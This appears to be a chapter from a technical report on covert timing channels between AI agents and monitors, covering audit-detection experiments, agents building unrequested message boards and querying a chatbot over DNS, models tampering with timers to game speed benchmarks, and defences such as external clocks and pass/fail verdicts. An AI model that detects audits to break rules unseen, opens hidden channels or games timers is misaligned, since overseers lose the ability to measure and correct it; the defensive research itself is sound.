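In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) measured how much timestamps can reveal. The information leaks from a checking system to the agent it checks, the opposite direction from the example review. The leak is unintentional, which makes it a side channel, and the checking system isn't a language model. But the agent receiving the information is, so the experiments are relevant to whether models can use timing information.

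The setting is a company that can't check everything an agent does. It audits a random share ε of the agent's episodes (separate attempts at a task) and uses the violations it finds to estimate how often the agent breaks the rules. The estimate is accurate only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not the company is auditing. If the agent breaks the rules in a share μ₁ of audited episodes and μ₀ of unaudited ones, the estimate is too low by an average of

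(1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁).

Zhu and colleagues ran a simulation in which a fifth of episodes were audited, and gave a scripted agent the audit schedule. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of 500 episodes, but the company estimated a rate of zero. Planted patches fail in the same way when a monitor can distinguish them from real ones.

The researchers then built a gate, a program that approves or blocks an agent's actions before they take effect. The gate ran extra checks in the background for audited episodes. They ran 1,000 pairs of episodes, each with one audited and one unaudited. The gate's decision and the recorded part of its response were the same in every pair, but the audit added about 6.8 milliseconds, roughly doubling the gate's typical delay.

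An agent using its own noisy clock would have needed between ten thousand and ten million measurements to get a useful reading of that difference. But the tools returned last-modified times accurate to the microsecond, so an agent could take two actions in one turn and compare their timestamps to get the delay. Given one such comparison, a statistical classifier could tell audited episodes from unaudited ones with a score of at least 0.99, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

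The agent could also make the signal larger by reading more, because the audit rechecked everything the agent had read. In one kind of episode, the typical gap between timestamps rose from 10 milliseconds to 58 when the agent read 32 extra items first. The same could happen in a code review if the monitor's checks take longer on a larger patch, since the agent chooses the patch's size.

### What the scripted program and the real model did with it

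Zhu and colleagues first tested a scripted adversary, an ordinary program that used the measured delays to calculate whether an audit was likely and broke the rules only when it wasn't. In every simulated series of episodes, the company's supposed upper limit on the violation rate was below the true rate.

The next experiment used a real language model. A prompt injection, which is text planted in material that the model reads, such as an email, told the model to take a harmful action unless the gate was slow. The model received the delay as a readable field. Its rate of harmful actions was 6.6 percentage points lower when the audit signal was present. If the signal had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant.

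The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 11 points or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect of 6.6. Two other tests, both with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and a written audit notice in place of the delay, help to put the result in context:

| What the model saw | What the planted text told it about audits | Fall in harmful actions | p-value before correction for several tests |
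|---|---|---|---|
| A written audit notice | Skip the action if a notice appears | 13.2 points (67.6% to 54.4%) | 0.003 |
| A written audit notice | Nothing | 7.4 points (83.1% to 75.7%) | 0.041 |
| The delay as a readable field | Skip the action if the gate is slow | 6.6 points | 0.093 |

Only the first result remained significant after correction. In that case, the model skipped only about one in five of the harmful actions it would otherwise have taken, even though the notice was in plain English and the instruction named it. The model may therefore have responded weakly to the delay because it didn't follow that kind of instruction consistently, not because it had trouble reading a number.

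The first two rows cover tasks on which the model was known to be vulnerable to planted instructions. When the instruction named the notice, the model broke the rules in 22.1% of unaudited episodes and 14.6% of audited ones, across all 560 combinations of task and planted text. If a fifth of episodes were audited, the true rate of rule-breaking would be 20.6%, but the company's estimate would average 14.6%.

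A monitor that follows a signal inconsistently can do similar damage. Suppose an honest monitor catches 90% of flawed patches, and a cooperating monitor recognises the four-second padding almost every time but acts on it in only one case out of five. The cooperating monitor would still catch 90% of planted flawed patches without padding, but about 72% of the agent's own flawed patches. The one-in-five figure comes from a different task, so this example is only an illustration.

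The experiment also leaves out a step that a model would need to exploit the leak by itself. Zhu and colleagues chose not to write an instruction that made the model compare timestamps across calls and hide what it was doing, because others could reuse it to evade audits. A separate live test of the real timing channel, with 500 episodes in each condition, found a difference of 3.1 points, which was again not significant. GPT-4.1 mini is also much less capable than the models in OpenAI's cache test, so these results are weak evidence about what the strongest models could do.

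The company can fix the audit leak without eliminating accurate delays by randomly deciding whether to audit each action, instead of deciding once for the whole episode. The delay on one action then reveals nothing about whether the company will audit the next. Padding every check to the same length worked less well. It reduced the classifier's score to about 0.07, but an agent could make audited checks run longer than the padded length by reading enough extra material. A company that audits its monitor's verdicts can avoid the problem more simply by choosing which ones to audit after the monitor has committed to them.

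### Communication that nobody asked for

OpenAI's agents created the message board described earlier in the company's package repository without being asked to. OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. The agent reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in the repository asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring the repository found notes like this one and started writing their own.

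OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. But it had given them shared credentials for the repository so they could install software, and the agents could use these to operate the message board without exploiting a vulnerability. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a month later, on-call staff decided the evaluation then under way didn't need to stop.

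The agents' activity made the repository unavailable on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credentials from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. On 8 July, agents built another board, putting messages in directory names instead of in files. They developed a protocol for sorting messages, addressing particular agents, sharing tools and settling conflicts.

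The second board is more worrying than the first for a company that relies on closing channels one at a time, because directory names aren't meant for messages and the agents turned to them within days of the new restrictions. OpenAI also notes that these agents had trained while the first board was available. They may have learned then that looking for messages from other agents helps with a task, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

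In a later incident, on 20 September, an internal research model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. According to Diario TI, its search tool found nothing useful, so the model improvised by sending questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and somebody cancelled the run about two and a half hours later. An alarm that takes several minutes would come too late to stop a signal in a forty-second test run, though the company could still hold the verdict until the check finished.

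In both incidents, models communicated unasked when it helped them with a task, but by much easier means than timing. Any agent that finds a written request for a file can understand it, so the agents on the first board didn't need to agree on a code beforehand. Without such a code, an agent couldn't tell what a 44-second test run meant. The notes also gave the agents useful information, such as credentials and working commands, which a few seconds of padding can't convey. And the agents were writing to others with similar tasks, while a monitor's task is to find fault with the agent's work.

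Training could change this if a company rewards an agent for getting its patches approved. If the monitor were more likely to approve patches after long test runs, the agent could learn to lengthen the runs even if no one had planned a signal. To reduce this risk, the company could hide the duration of test runs from the monitor during training, or reward the agent for correct code instead of approval.

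None of these cases involved an unprompted timing signal from an agent to a monitor that runs its code. The message boards and DNS queries carried text. The agents that communicated through the processor cache did so at OpenAI's request, and the model in the *Blindfold* timing test was instructed to watch for delays.

A company can test whether its own monitor responds to run time. It would add known flaws to patches the agent wrote, then randomly vary the run time shown to the monitor without changing the code. An honest monitor might object more often to slow code, but it has no good reason to approve a flawed patch because the tests took longer. The company would need about 390 flawed patches at each duration to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful approvals from 11% to 18%, as in the earlier example of a cautious cooperating monitor. A convention in which fast runs mean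 "approve" would be harder to recognise, since an honest monitor may also be more lenient towards fast code.

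## What a monitor loses without true timings

An honest monitor can use accurate timings to find faults that leave every test result unchanged and appear only in how long the code takes, or in what happens when two parts of it run at once. A company that hides timings from the monitor to close a covert channel also hides these faults.

The simplest loss is the ability to detect slow code. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to speed up widely used Python libraries, then ran the libraries' own tests. Depending on the system, between 1% and 18% of the patches passed the tests but made the code slower than before. More tests of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, since half of the tasks already had at least 7,723 tests covering the changed code. A monitor could detect many slow patches without a clock by using an exact instruction count, but the count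 misses waits for memory or a disk, and a dishonest monitor could also use it to detect padding added to the code as a signal.

A denial-of-service input is a small input that makes a program do an enormous amount of work, so an attacker can stall a service by sending a few of them. If a flaw in the date function doubles its work with each extra character in a malformed date, ten characters might take about a thousand steps, or a microsecond at a billion steps per second, while forty would take about a trillion steps, or eighteen minutes. A monitor that tries long dates needs only a time limit to find this flaw. Slower growth is harder to spot. If a date ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to process, both runs may finish within the limit, and the monitor can't tell them apart.

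A race condition is a fault that appears only when two threads run in an unlucky order, for example when one reads the library's table of time zones while another is halfway through rewriting it. A deterministic sandbox repeats the same order every time, so it never reveals a race that needs a different order. The company can make the sandbox use a different fixed order in each run, which should find many races and makes them repeatable. But some races occur only when two processor cores work at the same moment, and a system that runs one thread at a time can't produce them.

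### Cryptographic code and dudect

Cryptographic code can leak a secret through its run time. If a function checks a password character by character and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right, which lets an attacker find the password one character at a time. Programmers try to prevent such leaks with constant-time code, in which no branch or memory address depends on a secret.

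Reading the source code isn't enough to check this. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* reports that code which looks safe in this respect only sometimes stays safe after a compiler translates it for the processor. Counting instructions isn't enough either, because a clock that counts them treats every division alike. Many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others, as Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*.

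The tool dudect, which Reparaz and colleagues published in 2017, measures real run times instead. A test of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The tester chooses two groups of inputs that should take the same time, such as one fixed input repeated many times and a series of random ones.
2. The tool runs the code on both groups and records how many processor cycles each run takes.
3. It compares the two averages with Welch's t-test, t = (m₀ − m₁) / √(σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁). Here m is a group's average time, σ is its standard deviation and n is its number of measurements.
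4. A large t is evidence of a leak. *FreeSBee* (2026), which applies the method to an encryption program, uses a threshold of 4.5. If t stays below the threshold, the tester can keep measuring.

If both groups have the same noise σ, t should reach 4.5 after about 40 × (σ/d)² measurements per group, where d is the difference between their averages. KyberSlash, a real leak in an encryption scheme's reference code, causes a timing difference of about 20 cycles, or 7 nanoseconds on a 3 GHz processor. To detect it, the test needs about 1,000 measurements per group if the noise is 100 cycles, and about 100,000 if the noise is 1,000 cycles.

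Testers therefore work hard to reduce noise. Adjonyo and colleagues took 210,000 measurements per test by default, reserved processor cores for them and avoided containers. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) used a different statistical test and detected KyberSlash in 92% of trials with 1,826 measurements, but in only 69% with 785. To detect that a login page leaked whether a username existed, they needed 1,500 measurements on the same machine and about 7,000 over the internet.

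A clock that ticks every hundredth of a second can't show a difference of 7 nanoseconds in a single run. The monitor could repeat the operation ten million times and time the whole batch, which would increase the difference to 0.07 seconds. But a monitor that is free to do this can also measure the agent's padding, which is far larger than 7 nanoseconds.

The lack of true timings is a limited loss, because some tools find these leaks without a clock. They follow the secret through the program and flag any decision or memory address that depends on it. Adjonyo and colleagues used such tools to find faults in two signature schemes, LESS and Mirath, where dudect had raised no alarm, and the developers fixed the faults. However, in a small sample that the researchers checked by hand, 67% of one tool's alerts were false. These tools can also miss leaks that come from the hardware, so Adjonyo and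 colleagues recommend timing tests as a "last line of defense".

### How noisy speed measurements are

Slow code usually adds far more than 20 cycles, but measuring the slowdown still takes care. Ma and colleagues gave each test its own four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, kept background software on other cores, and installed everything in advance. The overall scores then varied by less than 0.5% between runs. Individual measurements can vary more, so they kept a task only if a human expert's patch had cut the run time by more than twice its standard deviation. *SWE-Opt* (2026) sets a similar threshold that includes variation between containers as well as within one.

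In the example review, half a second of noise would make the threshold one second. The four-second padding would then count as a real slowdown, but padding of half a second would pass as noise.

### Code that interferes with its own timer

A timer is useful only if the code under test can't tamper with it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes an early case. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. On one task of this type, METR counted 6 runs out of 24 that either overwrote the timer or copied the answer.

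Later cases suggest that other models do this too. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write faster programs for graphics processors, using a timer that measured only the main queue of work. In an early version, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to other queues, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions for gaming the evaluation. Some of these replaced the timing functions, others hid work in background threads, and some didn't involve the timer.

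In all these cases, the interference made code look faster and raised its score. None of it was a message to a monitor. But an agent whose code can change the timer's output can also choose the duration that the monitor reads, without padding or noise. The agent could then send the full 8.6 bits that a duration printed to the hundredth of a second can carry.

Lin and colleagues check that the timing functions are still in place after each run, count active threads, and have a language model check the code for tricks. These checks may miss new tricks. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids much of the problem by running the timer in a separate process that the generated code can't reach. It measures an AI model's entire run, including work on any thread or queue.

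A company can do the same in a code review by having a program outside the sandbox record when it starts the tests and when every process in the sandbox has ended. The company should also check the results outside the sandbox, because timing can't show whether the code did the work or copied an answer. The tested code may still behave differently when it detects a test, so Ma and colleagues reject patches that check their environment for signs of one.

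Moving the clock outside the program being tested is harder for cryptographic tests. In *FreeSBee*, the application under test generates its own timings. This is reasonable for developers checking their own code, but not for a company checking an agent's patch. The company could instead send each input from a separate process and time the reply, but this adds noise. If the noise rose to 3,000 cycles, or a microsecond, finding a 20-cycle leak would take about 1.8 million measurements, which is still only 36 seconds at 20 microseconds each.

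### Giving the monitor a verdict instead of a time

The company can take true measurements without showing them to the monitor. A program with no AI model in it times the patch and compares the result with a limit the company set beforehand. The monitor receives only a pass or fail result. SILENT already works in a similar way. The user chooses the smallest difference that matters, and the tool returns either "Violation" or "No Violation".

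For the date library, this could work as follows:

1. Before the agent starts work, the company times the current library at 40 seconds and sets a limit of 42.
2. The measuring program runs the patched library on a quiet machine, with the clock outside the sandbox.
3. It stores the exact times where only auditors can read them.
4. At a fixed time, it gives the monitor a pass or a fail.

A faster or slower run changes nothing that the monitor sees unless it crosses the limit. The earlier log₂(k) bound gives the most that ten runs could carry:

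| What the monitor receives | Possible reports | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict covering all ten runs | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pass or fail for each run | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10 bits |
| One of five grades for each run | 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million | About 23 bits |
| A duration from 40 to 44 seconds, to the hundredth, for each run | 401¹⁰, or about 10²⁶ | About 86 bits |

These limits assume that the outcome of each run can differ. If the monitor repeats the same tests ten times under the same conditions, it can learn about the patch only from the number of failures. That number has eleven possible values, so it carries at most about 3.5 bits. A monitor that chooses what to run can get closer to ten bits by adjusting the amount of work until it finds the point where the patch starts to fail.

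The count also assumes that the monitor has no other way to get a duration, such as running its own experiments or reading the printed output of the timed runs.

### Limiting the number of verdicts

A quota on verdicts caps the total information they can carry. If the monitor can request at most ten pass-or-fail verdicts, they can carry at most ten bits, whatever convention the agent and the monitor use. The quota has to cover the whole task, because if the agent can submit five versions of its patch and each brings a new quota, the cap rises to 50 bits.

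The monitor should limit the number of verdicts, but not the number of runs behind each one. If a race condition spoils one run in a thousand, ten runs have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while 4,600 have a 99% chance. The measuring program can do all 4,600 on real processor cores and report a single bit: whether any run failed. A cryptographic test can likewise reduce hundreds of thousands of timings to a one-bit verdict. The agent's other programs must stay off those machines, or they could affect the verdict.

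An agent could still send one bit by deliberately exceeding the limit. The company can prevent this by sending an engineer every patch that fails, before the monitor sees it. Every patch that reaches the monitor will then have passed, so the verdict carries no information. But some honest patches are slower for good reasons, such as a bug fix that needs an extra check, and these would have to wait for the engineer.

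### What the monitor can no longer investigate

A failed verdict doesn't show which function is slow, and this is hard to work out even with full timings. Ma and colleagues analysed successful patches from five agent systems and found that about 70% of the experts' improvements came from functions the agents hadn't improved. With only a pass or a fail, the monitor might have to guess. An engineer with access to the exact timings could take over the diagnosis, but would then need to keep them out of any comments the monitor reads.

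The monitor also can't easily follow up a suspicion. If it suspects that long dates cause trouble, it needs to know how the run time grows as dates get longer. It could have the measuring program test several lengths, each against its own limit, but every answer uses up part of the quota, and an honest monitor may run out before it finds the fault.

Small slowdowns can also build up. With a limit of 5%, ten patches that each make the library 4% slower would all be reported to the monitor as passes, though together they would make it 48% slower. The measuring program can catch this by comparing each patch with a fixed earlier release as well as with the previous version.
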